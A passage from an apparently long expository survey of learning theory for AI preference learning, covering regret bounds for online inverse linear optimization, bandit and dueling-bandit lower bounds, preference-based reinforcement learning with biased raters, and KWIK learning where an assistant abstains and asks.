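The best upper bounds took nine years to fall to that level. The original learner, which Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider published in 2017, had regret of order √T. Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues (2021), in *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms*, reached order d log T. They also found a bound that doesn't depend on T but grows exponentially with the number of features. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues then achieved d log T with a learner whose computation per round doesn't increase over time.

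The logarithm of T was hard to remove. A vote at one tolerance ε limits the number of rounds that lose more than ε to order d log(1/ε), but every other round may still lose up to ε, which can add up to εT over T rounds. Setting ε to 1/T keeps that total to at most 1, but the limit on the number of larger mistakes then becomes of order d log T.

Dewasurendra removed the logarithm in August 2026 by combining grids for every tolerance (½, ¼, ⅛ and so on) in a single vote. Each time the tolerance halves, the bound on the number of mistakes larger than the tolerance rises by only about d, and each newly counted mistake can add only half as much loss as before. The sum converges, so total regret is of order d for any horizon. But the vote needs enormous grids. A month later, Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, achieved the same order of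 regret with a learner that needs only about d² arithmetic operations per round.

Also in September, *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) lowered the regret bound to order √d, the lowest order any learner can achieve. But the constant in front of √d is 2²¹, or about two million. With 100 features the bound is about 21 million. Since a learner can lose at most 2 per round, this is no better than the trivial bound for the first ten million rounds. The algorithm is also impractical to run, because the number of optimisation problems the learner solves in each round may grow exponentially with d.

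Gupta and colleagues solved both problems in October. Their learner keeps one estimate of the person's weights. When the person picks something other than what the learner recommended, it moves the estimate in the direction given by the difference between the two options. It takes longer steps in directions where it has less evidence.

Cai and colleagues' learner works similarly but never deletes its records of past evidence. It has to give each record little weight, because heavy records would shorten the steps so much that the estimate could stall before reaching the true weights. Gupta and colleagues' learner drops a record once the estimate has moved far enough from where it was when the learner made the record. The records can then be heavy without stalling the estimate, which reduces the regret bound by a factor of √d. Its regret stays below 13√d for every horizon.

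| Learner | Order of regret | Limit for 100 features | Computation per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dewasurendra | d | 923 | Exponential in d |
| Cai and colleagues | d | 2,078 | About d² operations |
| Sakaue | √d | 20,971,520 | No polynomial limit proved |
| Gupta and colleagues | √d | 128 | Polynomial in d and T |
| Any learner | √d | At least 10 in the worst case | Unlimited |

AI systems did much of this work. Sakaue obtained the main result in long discussions with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Colosseum, an automated research system built on Google's Gemini 4, found Gupta and colleagues' entire proof, and the proof checker Lean has verified their results.

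The limit depends on which weights are possible as well as how many there are. If the weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, a person who cares more about one feature must care less about others. In this case, Sakaue (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search*, proves a regret of order log d, so multiplying the number of features d by a hundred adds only a constant to the bound.

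### Small total loss, endless mistakes

A finite limit on regret doesn't limit the number of wrong choices. Suppose a person values an hour of free time at some fixed sum between $0 and $100, and the assistant decides whether to buy services that each save an hour. An adversary sets each price at the midpoint of the values still possible, starting at $50, and then rules the assistant's decision wrong. Each mistake costs the difference between the price and what the hour is worth to the person, which is at most $50 the first time, $25 the second, and half as much each time after that. The assistant can therefore make mistakes forever at a total cost of no more than $100.

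At most six of the mistakes cost more than $1. In general, a learner whose total regret never exceeds R makes at most R/ε mistakes that each lose more than ε. For 100 features, Gupta and colleagues' bound allows up to 1,275 mistakes that each lose more than 0.1. Smaller mistakes hardly matter to a person who cares only about lost value, but a person who has to correct every wrong booking also spends time on the corrections.

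*Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (Kitaoka, 2026) obtains a finite mistake count by ruling out near-ties. It assumes that some possible set of weights, not necessarily the person's own, rates the person's choice above every other option by a margin of at least γ in every round. The learner changes its estimate only after a mistake.

The proof is another piece of accounting. When the learner makes a mistake, its own estimate rates its recommendation at least as high as the person's choice, while the weights with the margin rate it at least γ lower. Each mistake therefore adds at least γ to the disagreement between the two, and K mistakes add at least Kγ. But a standard result about gradient descent, which moves the estimate a small step after each mistake, keeps the total disagreement below √2 · LD√K. Here D is the greatest distance between two possible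 sets of weights, and L is the greatest distance between the person's choice and any other option. Both can be true only if

K ≤ 2L²D² / γ².

A second method, the online Newton step, also tracks the directions it has explored. Its limit depends on d but rises more slowly as the margin shrinks. The table gives both limits for ten features with L = 1 and D = 2.

| Margin γ | Limit on mistakes, gradient descent | Limit on mistakes, online Newton step |
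|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 800 | about 1,500 |
| 0.01 | 80,000 | about 24,400 |
| 0.001 | 8,000,000 | about 335,800 |

Kitaoka shows that a margin always exists if features take whole-number values within a fixed range and the person's best option is always unique. But the guaranteed margin may be tiny. For ten yes-or-no features, it is about one in 16 million, and the better of the two limits is then around 39 billion mistakes.

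That figure reflects the method more than the person. Two options with ten yes-or-no features can differ in 29,524 ways, ignoring which option comes first. Each difference divides the possible weights into those that favour one option and those that favour the other. Together, these divisions distinguish at most about 2¹¹⁶ kinds of people, so the halving algorithm would make no more than 116 mistakes if the learner could list them all.

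The number of mistakes can be small for a practical learner too, if the choices have a simple structure. Suppose the assistant fills three free slots in the person's week from ten kinds of activity, not all of them available every week. The best plan is always the three available activities with the highest weights, so only the ranking of the ten matters. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Oki and Sakaue, 2026) analyses a broad class of such problems. Its simplest learner keeps a list of pairs of activities whose order it knows, and recommends the best plan under any ranking that fits the list. Each wrong plan adds at least one new pair. Ten activities form only 45 pairs, so the assistant makes at most 45 mistakes.

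Halving would do better still, making at most 21 mistakes with ten activities, because there are about 3.6 million possible rankings. For d activities, this limit grows in proportion to d log d, and a more refined learner from Oki and Sakaue achieves regret of the same order.

### What the bounds assume

Nearly all of these results require values to be linear in features that the learner can measure. A person who would accept a noisy hotel or a remote one, but not a hotel that is both, has no fixed weights for noise and distance. The designer can fix this by adding "noisy and remote" as a feature, which increases d. If the designer leaves out a feature that matters, such as how the hotel treats its staff, there may be no correct weights for the learner to find.

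Dewasurendra's vote also works for values that aren't linear, including those that a neural network of limited size can represent. The guarantee is weak, though, because for a network with p parameters, the limit on regret is more than 3p times the largest possible loss in one round. With a million parameters, the learner could make the worst possible choice in each of the first three million rounds and still stay within the limit.

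The guarantee also requires the person's weights to stay fixed. An agent that uses the ellipsoid method permanently discards candidate weights, so it may keep surprising a person whose weights later change to ones it has discarded.

The basic bounds assume that the person always picks or demonstrates the best option by their own values. Gupta and colleagues can relax this assumption a little. If regret is measured against what the person chose, that choice need only be at least as good as the learner's recommendation. If the person's choices fall short of their own best by a total of C, Sakaue's November paper shows that regret against those choices is at most of order √d + d^(1/4) · √C, so a few small lapses add little regret.

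## How much regret is unavoidable when human feedback is noisy or partial?

Most of the bounds so far assume that the person always chooses or answers correctly by their own values. Real people answer differently on different days. A learner also often sees only how the person reacted to what it did, not how they would have reacted to the alternative. Noise raises the unavoidable regret, and combined with partial feedback it can make that regret grow forever.

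### Telling two options apart

Suppose the assistant summarises the person's email every morning, in either a short or a long style. The person rates each summary useful or not useful, and the rating depends partly on their mood. One style is useful 55% of the time and the other 45%, so their values differ by Δ = 0.1. The assistant knows these percentages but not which style is better.

After n verdicts on the short style, the expected number of "useful" verdicts is either 0.55n or 0.45n, a gap of Δn = 0.1n. But chance typically moves the count by about √n/2. After 25 verdicts, the gap and the typical chance variation are both 2.5, so the count is weak evidence. After 270 verdicts, the gap is 27 and the typical variation is about 8, so the assistant can pick the better style with 95% confidence.

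The difference grows with n but the noise grows only with √n, so the number of verdicts needed is proportional to 1/Δ². If one style is useful 50.5% of the time and the other 49.5%, then Δ = 0.01 and the assistant needs about 27,000 verdicts, which would take about 74 years at one verdict each morning.

In a *two-point argument*, theorists construct two possible worlds that call for different choices but produce almost the same observations. Until the learner has enough observations to tell the worlds apart, any rule that does well in one does badly in the other.

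The argument also gives the unavoidable loss. Averaged over the two worlds, no strategy does better than using whichever style the verdicts favour so far. A "useful" for one style counts the same as a "not useful" for the other, so the better style's lead goes up by one with probability 0.55 and down by one with probability 0.45. The assistant errs whenever that lead is negative, and half the time when it is zero. Over an unlimited horizon, the expected number of errors is exactly 1/(2Δ²), which is 50 for a gap of 0.1 and 5,000 for a gap of 0.01. Each error loses Δ useful summaries on average, so the expected total loss is 1/(2Δ), which is 5 useful summaries for the larger gap and 50 for the smaller one, even though each error loses less when the gap is smaller.

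That total is finite, even though every verdict is noisy. It stays finite because each verdict tells the assistant something about both styles.

### Seeing only the result of what it tried

Now suppose the assistant doesn't know the percentages. It then learns nothing about the long style from a verdict on the short one. Learning theorists call this a *bandit* problem, after a gambler facing several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") who sees only the payout of the machine they play. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, considered clinical trials a more worthy example. A doctor sees how a patient responds to the treatment given, but not how the same patient would have responded to another.

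They proved that the total loss in such a problem keeps growing. The theorem covers every learner whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T (such as T^0.01) on every fixed problem. This condition excludes a learner that always uses the short style, which has no regret when the short style happens to be better and loses Δ every morning when it isn't. The theorem also assumes that any option might, for all the learner knows, be slightly better than the current best. Then on every fixed problem where the options are not all equally good, as T goes to infinity, regret is at least

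(sum of Δⱼ / Iⱼ over all inferior options j) · ln T.

Here Δⱼ is how much worse option j is than the best one, and Iⱼ measures the average evidence from one trial of option j against its being as good as the best. For two styles that are useful 45% and 55% of the time, I is about 0.020, and for 49.5% and 50.5% it is about 0.0002. In both cases I is close to 2Δ², so 1/I scales as 1/Δ², as in the two-point argument.

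The proof compares two worlds. In the real one, the long style is useful 45% of the time and the short style 55%. The altered one is the same except that the long style is useful slightly more than 55% of the time. A learner that meets the condition must use the long style on nearly all mornings in the altered world, so the chance that it tries the long style only a few times there is barely more than 1/T. But m trials of the long style typically make the observed feedback more likely in one world than in the other by a factor of at most about e^(mI). If m is clearly below ln T / I, this factor is too small to offset the 1/T, so trying the long style so rarely is improbable in the real world too. The learner must therefore try the inferior style about ln T / I times.

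A learner that stops trying the long style gets no more evidence about it, and the early verdicts on that style may have been unlucky. The longer the horizon, the more regret a wrong dismissal would add, so the learner has to keep retrying the style. The table compares this with the case where each verdict gives evidence about both styles.

| | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts needed for 95% confidence | 270 | 27,000 |
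| Expected total loss if each verdict bears on both styles | 5 | 50 |
| Extra trials of the worse style for each tenfold increase in T, if each verdict bears on one style | 115 | 11,500 |
| Extra loss from those trials | 11.5 | 115 |

The last two rows give long-horizon limits that can't be improved. Lai and Robbins built learners that reach these limits by going back to an option as long as an optimistic estimate of its value is at least as high as the estimate for the current leader.

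Salomon, Audibert and El Alaoui (2011), in *Regret lower bounds and extended Upper Confidence Bounds policies*, showed that no logarithmic lower bound on regret holds in general for learners that are only required to have average regret approaching zero. Such a learner can explore less often on some problems, but with larger losses on others.

The log T bound means that a person's assistant must occasionally and deliberately do what the evidence suggests the person dislikes. This does little harm when the assistant is summarizing emails, but some actions are too dangerous to try.

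### The worst problem for a given horizon

Lai and Robbins's bound applies to a fixed problem as the number of rounds grows, while the other classic bound fixes the number of rounds, T, before the problem is chosen. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) considers K options whose values an adversary may change from round to round. For every learner, every K and every T ≥ K, some problem forces an expected regret of at least a constant times √(KT). That problem has fixed probabilities, according to lecture slides from the Budapest University of Technology and Economics, so the bound also holds for a person whose values never change.

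With two options, the bound follows from the email example. Suppose the horizon T is 10,000 mornings. A gap of 0.1 is easy to detect, and with a gap of 0.0001 the learner could lose at most one useful summary in total. The worst gap lies in between, around 1/√T = 0.01, where the learner has enough evidence to tell the options apart only near the end. At that gap, the best possible learner loses about 26 useful summaries. Over a million mornings, the worst gap is about 0.001 and the loss is about 258, so a horizon 100 times as long multiplies the loss by ten.

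The adversary picks one of K options at random and makes it better than the rest by about √(K/T). The learner can try each option only T/K times on average, which is roughly the number of trials needed to detect a gap of that size. It therefore uses the wrong option in a constant fraction of the T rounds, so its regret is on the order of T · √(K/T) = √(KT). IISc's *Lecture 14 Scribe Notes* finish the proof by averaging over the K possible positions of the best option, since a high average loss means the loss is high for at least one position.

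The two bounds are compatible because in the second one the problem gets harder as the horizon grows. On any fixed problem, a good learner's regret eventually grows only like log T, but when that begins depends on the gap, which the learner doesn't know. Anyone who wants a guarantee for the next 10,000 rounds therefore has to rely on the √(KT) bound, which some learners match up to a constant, as *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) notes.

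### Learning from comparisons

People often find it easier to compare two things than to rate one. In a *dueling bandit* problem, the learner shows two options in each round and the person picks one. The pick is noisy, and the learner never sees a value for either option.

A simple reduction shows that comparisons don't make the problem easier. *Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) assumes that the chance of preferring one option to another rises linearly with the difference in their values. Any dueling learner can then be used on an ordinary bandit problem by trying both options in each duel and choosing a winner from the results. If the results are "useful" and "not useful" verdicts, for example, the option with the better verdict wins and a coin flip decides ties, which gives exactly the win probabilities the dueling learner expects. The resulting ordinary learner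 has twice the dueling learner's regret over twice as many rounds, so dueling regret must be at least half the minimum regret for the ordinary problem over that many rounds.

The current lower bounds for fixed problems have the same form as Lai and Robbins's. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) considers N options in a strict order, where the person picks the better of any two with probability ½ + Δ. Regret rises by one each time the learner shows two different options, since at least one of them isn't the best. If a learner's regret grows more slowly than any power of the horizon T on every such order, its regret is at least (N − 1)/(4Δ²) · ln T in the long run. The exact constant in the proof is nearly twice as large. With ten options and Δ = 0.1, the exact constant implies about 1,000 more comparisons of different options for each tenfold increase in the horizon.

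*Fusing Reward and Dueling Feedback in Stochastic Bandits* (2025) proves that regret over T rounds still grows at least in proportion to log T when a learner receives ratings as well as comparisons. For each inferior option, the best such learner relies on whichever kind of feedback adds less regret.

### Comparing whole courses of action

In *preference-based reinforcement learning*, an agent acts over many steps, and people compare complete runs rather than single choices. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train language models, is the best-known case. Several people or automated graders often supply the comparisons, which may be biased as well as noisy.

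The trade-off between the two is the subject of Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*. After each of T runs, M sources compare it with a run by a fixed reference policy. An ideal judge would prefer the agent's run with some probability, and each source's probability may differ from the ideal one by a total of at most ω over all T runs. Regret measures how much less often the ideal judge prefers the agent's runs to the reference than it would prefer those of the best policy. Up to logarithmic factors, every learner has a regret of at least

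max(√(T/M), ω)

on some problem, and the paper's own algorithm comes close to this when the agent knows how its actions affect the world.

Noise in the feedback adds one term to the regret, and more raters reduce it. Going from one rater to 100 cuts this term from about 100 to 10 over 10,000 runs. Bias adds a second term, which more raters can't reduce if they share the bias. Suppose a rater's total bias is limited to ω. The rater can hide a gap of Δ between two runs by answering as if they were equally good, which uses up Δ of that limit. The rater can do this ω/Δ times, and the learner may lose about Δ each time, so the total loss is of order ω.

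Suppose every rater's probabilities are off by one percentage point on every run, perhaps because all the raters slightly favour long answers. Then ω is 100 after 10,000 runs and 10,000 after a million. Because ω grows in proportion to the number of runs, no learner can guarantee that its average regret goes to zero, no matter how many raters it has.

Ignoring bias in the labels can increase regret. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which a learner that pools all labels and treats them as unbiased has regret of order ω√T. With ω = 10 and T = 10,000 runs, that is about 1,000, compared with about 100 for a better method with a single rater.

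Upper bounds for unbiased comparisons also grow like √T, matching the lower bound's growth with T. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists earlier results of order d√T and d³√T for linear models, where d is the number of features, leaving out other factors. The dependence on d therefore varies a good deal between methods.

### When the person chooses badly

A person who picks from a menu gives the learner more information than a verdict on one summary, but the pick may not be what they would most value. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* studies this for linear value functions with d weights. If the person's choices fall short of their own best by a total of C over T rounds, the learner's regret against those choices is at most of order

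d ln T + √(C · d ln T).

The proof bounds the regret R by an expression that itself depends on R. The algorithm, MetaGrad, runs many copies of an online learner with different step sizes. It keeps R below about √(aV) + a, where a is of order d ln T and V is the sum of the squared losses in individual rounds. If the person always chooses best, no loss is negative, so V is at most a constant times R. Then R is at most about √(aR) + a, so R is at most of order a. When the person chooses badly, some losses are negative because the learner did better than the person. The negative losses total at most C in absolute value, so V is at most of order R + C, and solving for R gives the bound.

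With ten weights, a million rounds and a person who loses 0.01 per round, C is 10,000. Ignoring constants, the learner then does only about 1,300 worse than the person in total. Sakaue's later bound for the same problem removes the logarithm.

But regret here is measured against what the person did, so it doesn't include the 10,000 that the person lost. Measured against the person's best options, regret can grow in proportion to T. For example, if the person always takes the first item on the menu, their choices contain no information about what they value, and no learner could do well.

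Dewasurendra bounds the learner's total loss against the best options at order C + d. Adjusting the method can bring the multiple of C arbitrarily close to 1, but this makes the second term larger. The learner is therefore guaranteed to do almost as well as the person, but not guaranteed to do better.

In practice, a learner may still choose better than the person it learns from. Dewasurendra tested the method on film ratings from ten MovieLens users. In each of 256 rounds, the learner recommended one of ten films and then saw which of them the user had rated highest. Total loss averaged 3.5 for the learner's choices and 14.8 for the users' own top-rated films, because the learner averaged out quirks in individual ratings. But the "true" values used to measure loss came from a model fitted to the same ratings, and the learner had to find only one number for each user. The result shows that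 noise in choices can cancel out when the model of the person is right, which nobody can take for granted.

Occasional lapses are easier to deal with if they produce contradictions. In the weekly-planning example, suppose the person's choices imply that they prefer swimming to reading, reading to cooking, and cooking to swimming. At least one choice must have been a lapse. Oki and Sakaue's learner checks for such cycles and restarts when it finds one. If the person lapses in k rounds, the learner's regret is of order (k + 1) · d log d, even without being given k in advance.

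Other learners are more fragile. Cai and colleagues' learner keeps its total loss finite because its steps shrink so fast that its estimate can move only a limited distance. With corrupted choices its regret is of order d + C, but the designer has to set the step sizes using an upper bound on C. If that bound is too low, corrupted choices can push the estimate so far off that it never recovers, and the learner would keep losing a fixed amount per round even if the person chose perfectly from then on.

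### When the loss stops growing

A learner's total loss may keep growing even as its average loss approaches zero. Cai and colleagues illustrate this with a medical resident who learns from a senior physician and, over a long enough career, keeps incurring losses.

When the human's choices are exact, total regret can stay finite. With d features it is at most 13√d, or about 41 for ten features. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* points out that if the learner instead sees only a noisy rating of its own action, the lower bound on regret after T rounds is of order d√T, which is about 10,000 for ten features and a million rounds.

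Noise alone doesn't make regret grow without limit, as the first email example showed. Sakaue gives a more general case. The learner guesses a number, such as the most the person would pay for an hour's help with a given task, and the person answers "too high" or "too low". The answer is wrong with a fixed probability p below one half. The expected total error is then of order √d/(1 − 2p)² for any horizon, and no learner can improve on that order. Noise multiplies the total by about 1.6 if the person answers wrongly 10% of the time, and by 100 if they do so 45% of the time.

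This depends on the person being equally reliable whether the guess is off by one cent or by $20. Most models of human comparisons assume that answers approach a coin toss as the two options get closer in value. The learner then needs about 1/Δ² answers to resolve a gap of Δ. For any horizon T, some gaps are too small to resolve in time, so the worst-case loss grows like √T.

How much this growth matters depends on why the answers are so noisy. If the person can't tell two summaries apart because they are almost equally useful, each wrong choice loses an amount that hardly anyone would notice. But two actions can also look alike because they differ only in a one-in-a-thousand chance of something terrible. The difference in value may then be large, but the learner would still need thousands of trials to detect it.

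## Can a learner avoid every mistake by saying "I don't know"?

Almost every learner so far has had to commit itself in every round, and has learned some of what it knows by making mistakes. A learner that can say "I don't know" and is then told the right answer can avoid mistakes altogether, if its hypothesis class contains the truth and the answers are exact. Each "I don't know" is in effect a question. For some classes the learner needs about as many questions as a guessing learner makes mistakes, and for others it needs thousands of times more.

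### The rules of the game

Li and colleagues define KWIK learning as a game in which the learner and its environment are both given the hypothesis class H and two numbers, ε and δ. The environment picks the true function from H, then picks a case in each round, possibly in response to what the learner has done so far. The learner predicts a value or abstains. A run fails if any prediction differs from the true value by more than ε, and the probability of a failed run must be at most δ.

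The number of abstentions in a run must also stay within a limit B(ε, δ), which ideally grows no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that describe H. Without this limit, a learner could avoid every mistake by always abstaining. The limit must hold even if no hypothesis in H is right, although the predictions need not be accurate in that case.

Every abstention here is a query, and the answer may be noisy. The learner gets no feedback after a prediction. When answers are exact, it loses no information this way, because it predicts only what it could already work out.

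*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK as the extreme case in which a mistake carries an infinite penalty and an abstention a finite one, so abstaining any number of times is better than making one mistake. The idea is older than the name. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, cites work from 1988 on "reliable learning".

### From exploring to asking

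The framework came from reinforcement learning, where an agent has to explore an unfamiliar environment efficiently. Li and colleagues started from algorithms such as Rmax, which Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002. Rmax estimates how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. It treats an estimate as known once there are enough observations, and until then it steers the agent to collect more. This limits the number of steps on which the agent behaves clearly worse than it could.

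The algorithm depends on never treating a guess as an established value. A guarantee that holds only for randomly drawn cases would not help, because the agent's own decisions determine which cases it meets. KWIK therefore makes no assumption about where cases come from.

Li and colleagues illustrate the danger of guessing with an agent that repeatedly travels to the same destination by one of three routes. Each stretch of road has three measurable features, and its cost is their weighted sum. The true weights are 1, 2 and 0, but the agent has to learn them. It tries the middle route and finds that stretches with features (1, 1, 1) cost 3 and a stretch with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 also fit these observations. They imply a cost of 13 for the middle route and 14 for each of the others, so an agent that uses them will keep taking the middle route, even though the top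 route costs only 12.

A KWIK learner works out which costs its observations determine. A stretch with features (0, 1, 1) must cost 3 − 1 = 2, because (0, 1, 1) is (1, 1, 1) minus (1, 0, 0). But the middle route doesn't determine the cost of (0, 0, 1), which occurs on the top route. The agent provisionally assumes that this cost is zero, tries the top route and discovers that the route has the lowest cost.

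In this example, the learner tries an option because it doesn't know the result. That is fine for a road, but a person wants an assistant to hold back when it can't tell whether an action would ruin them. In value learning, the learner therefore has to ask the person, who must be able to answer without anyone carrying out the action.

### Predicting only when every candidate agrees

The simplest KWIK learner for a finite class is the *enumeration algorithm*. Like halving, it keeps a list of the hypotheses that fit every answer so far. If they all give the same answer to a new case, it predicts that answer. If any two disagree, it abstains, receives the right answer and deletes every hypothesis that got it wrong. The true hypothesis always stays on the list, so a unanimous prediction is always right. The algorithm deletes at least one hypothesis each time it abstains, so it abstains at most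 |H| − 1 times.

This can greatly reduce the number of answers a learner needs. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a regular at a bar starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain other regular is there to keep the peace. The owner doesn't know who either man is and wants to predict which groups of regulars will fight. With 20 regulars there are more than a million possible groups, but only 20 × 19 = 380 ways to assign the two roles, so the enumeration algorithm needs at most 379 answers.

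The assistant with 1,024 possible cut-offs asks at most 1,023 questions. It reaches that limit in the case that was also worst for the cautious guesser, where the person tolerates everything and requests arrive in rising order of risk. At step 1, only a cut-off of 0 would stop the action. Because the cut-offs give different results, the assistant asks, and the answer removes only the cut-off of 0. At step 2, the only remaining cut-off that would stop the action is 1, so the assistant asks again and removes only that one. This continues through step 1,023.

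An assistant that memorised the answer for each step would ask just as many questions. Knowing that the person has a cut-off reduces the worst-case number of mistakes from 1,023 to 10, but it doesn't reduce the worst-case number of questions.

A learner that must never err cannot do better, because whenever two remaining cut-offs disagree, either could be the true one. Sayedi and colleagues also note that |H| − 1 is the best possible limit for this class. Accepting a 1% chance of failure hardly helps. Before any step in the rising order, a person who tolerates everything has given the same answers as a person whose cut-off lies just below that step. The assistant can therefore guess "let through" at that step with a probability of at most 1%, or it would fail the second person more than 1% of the time. So it still asks the first person more than 1,000 questions on average.

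The halving algorithm would make at most one mistake in this order, whatever the person's cut-off. It would guess "let through" until the person objected, and that objection would show exactly where the cut-off is. All 1,023 questions together therefore prevent at most one mistake.

Other orders require far fewer questions. The bisecting sequence that forced ten mistakes takes only ten questions. If the cut-off is 400 and each step comes up once in random order, the assistant asks fewer than 14 questions on average, because it asks only about scores between the highest it has seen the person allow and the lowest it has seen them stop. Unfortunately, developers might deliberately choose the rising order, which requires the most questions, by starting an assistant on mild tasks and gradually trusting it with riskier ones.

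### Why an answer can remove so little

Each mistake by the halving algorithm removes at least half of its candidates. A KWIK learner has to abstain even if a thousand candidates agree and only one disagrees. If that one turns out to be wrong, the abstention has removed only one candidate. In the same case, the halving algorithm guesses with the majority and is correct, so its mistake count doesn't rise.

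Any KWIK learner becomes a guessing learner with the same limit on mistakes if it guesses whenever it would have abstained. The reverse conversion can fail badly. A guessing learner made only one mistake with the guest who dislikes exactly one of 1,000 dishes, but a KWIK learner may have to ask about 999 dishes, since any dish it hasn't asked about could be the disliked one.

Li and colleagues' example is a class of rules called conjunctions. Suppose a person judges hotels by 20 yes-or-no features and has a fixed list of demands, such as "a lift" and "no bar". A hotel is acceptable if it meets every demand. A guessing learner can predict "unacceptable" unless the hotel meets every demand that the person might still have. The learner is wrong about the first acceptable hotel, but learns that the person doesn't demand the opposite of any of that hotel's features. This leaves at most 20 possible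 demands. Each later mistake is about an acceptable hotel that fails at least one of them, so the learner can cross that one off. It therefore makes at most 21 mistakes.

A KWIK learner learns much less from the answer "unacceptable", because it doesn't find out which demand the hotel failed. Li and colleagues give a lower bound of 2^(n/2) abstentions for n features, up to a constant factor, and a simple argument gives a larger one. The person might have a demand about every feature, so that only one of the 1,048,576 possible combinations is acceptable. Until an acceptable hotel turns up, any combination the learner hasn't seen could be that one, so it may have to abstain 1,048,575 times.

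In all 21 of its mistakes, the guessing learner turns down a good hotel. Someone who minds this less than a bad booking would surely prefer 21 such mistakes to a million questions, as long as they can see which hotels the assistant turned down and correct its mistakes.

Li and colleagues left open whether a single measure of a class could determine the number of abstentions, as the Littlestone dimension does for mistakes. For exact yes-or-no answers, the *eluder dimension* determines this number. It is the length of the longest list of cases where, for each case, some hypothesis agrees with the truth on all earlier cases but not on that one. A learner that never errs must abstain on exactly these cases.

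In *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, Li, Foster and colleagues (2021) report that the eluder dimension is n for cut-offs on a scale of n steps. They also prove that it is finite exactly when the *threshold dimension* and the *star number* are both finite. The threshold dimension is the length of the longest list of cases on which the class contains a full set of cut-offs. The star number is the length of the longest list on which, for each case, some member of the class differs from the truth only on that case, as with a menu where any one dish could be the only one disliked. A class that can force unlimited questions must therefore contain either ever longer scales of cut-offs or ever longer menus of this kind.

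Only the cut-offs can force a guessing learner to make unlimited mistakes. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recounts that a class is online learnable, meaning it has a finite mistake bound, if and only if its threshold dimension is finite. On an endless menu, a learner that always predicts "likes it" makes only one mistake, while a KWIK learner may have to say "I don't know" forever.

### Numbers instead of yes or no

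The number of questions also depends on how the person answers. If the answers are only "stop" or "let through" and risk is measured on a continuous scale, the number of questions, like the number of mistakes, has no finite limit, because some gap always remains between the highest score allowed and the lowest score stopped. If the person instead says how far the action lies above or below their cut-off, the learner knows the cut-off exactly after one answer.

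When answers are yes-or-no, allowing a small tolerance makes the number of questions finite again. If missing the cut-off by up to 0.001 in either direction does no harm, the assistant can safely predict whenever a score is within 0.001 of either edge of the gap. Each question then narrows the gap by more than 0.001, so the assistant asks fewer than 1,000. A guessing learner with the same tolerance made at most ten mistakes that mattered.

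A learner needs few questions if the value function is linear and the answers are exact numbers. It stores the features and value of every case it has asked about. If a new case is a weighted sum of the stored ones, as (0, 1, 1) was in the road example, its value is the same weighted sum of their values, and the learner can predict it without knowing the weights. Otherwise it asks. Each question adds a case that is independent of the previous ones, and with d features there can be at most d independent cases. A person with ten fixed weights therefore answers at most ten questions. By comparison, the voting method allows up to 53 surprises and the ellipsoid method up to 1,065, but those learners see only which action the person thinks best, not how much it is worth.

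The form of the person's answer can greatly affect how many questions the learner needs. In the hotel example, the number of demands that a hotel fails is a linear function of its 20 features plus a constant. If the person reports this number instead of just "unacceptable", the learner needs at most 21 questions rather than a million.

| What the learner has to find out | Most mistakes when guessing | Most questions with yes-or-no answers | Most questions with exact numerical answers |
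|---|---|---|---|
| A cut-off on a scale of 1,023 steps | 10 | 1,023 | 1 |
| A cut-off on a continuous scale | No limit | No limit | 1 |
| Demands about 20 hotel features | 21 | 1,048,575 | 21 |

Some nonlinear values are just as easy to learn. Li and colleagues consider a function that gives the distance from an unknown point in a plane. The point might be a person's ideal combination of room temperature and brightness, with discomfort proportional to the distance from it. The first answer places the ideal on a circle, and the second usually narrows it to two points. The learner can already predict some cases, because every combination on the line through the first two combinations is equally far from both possible ideals. A third answer, for a combination off that line, settles which one is correct.

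The learner doesn't need to know in advance which form the person's values take. It can run a separate KWIK learner for each form and ask whenever one of them abstains or two of them disagree. In a worked example, the unknown function is either a straight line or the distance from an unknown point. The learner learns that the value is 2 at position 2 and 4 at position 8. At position 1, the straight line predicts 5/3 and the distance function predicts 3, so the learner asks again, receives the answer 3 and discards the straight line.

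### When the answers are noisy

Few people could say exactly how many units of value a hotel is worth to them, or give the same figure twice. KWIK allows for this by letting the learner see a noisy version of the true value. The simplest noisy case is a coin with an unknown probability of heads, such as the chance that a person will find a short email summary useful on a given morning. The learner abstains T times and from then on predicts the average of what it saw. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that this average is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2Tε²). Setting this equal to δ gives the limit

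B(ε, δ) = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

To estimate the true probability to within 0.05 with 99% confidence, the learner needs 1,060 answers, which takes almost three years at one answer each morning. If it could observe the probability directly, it would need only one observation.

Rmax is essentially a large collection of such coins, one for each combination of state, action and next state. An assistant could treat a person's attitudes to 100 unrelated kinds of request in the same way. To keep the overall chance of failure at 1%, it would have to learn each attitude with 99.99% confidence, and the limit would be about 198,000 questions in total.

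Noise also raises the limit for linear values. For d weights and a tolerance of ε, Li and colleagues report that it rises from d to order d³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. With ten weights and a tolerance of 0.1, that is ten million, before multiplying by any constant. This is only an upper bound for one algorithm. Balsubramani cites a limit of order d/ε², which is 1,000 for the same values, but it requires the environment to fix all the cases in advance instead of reacting to the learner. An assistant whose advice changes what people ask next would not meet that condition.

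### Predicting human judgments

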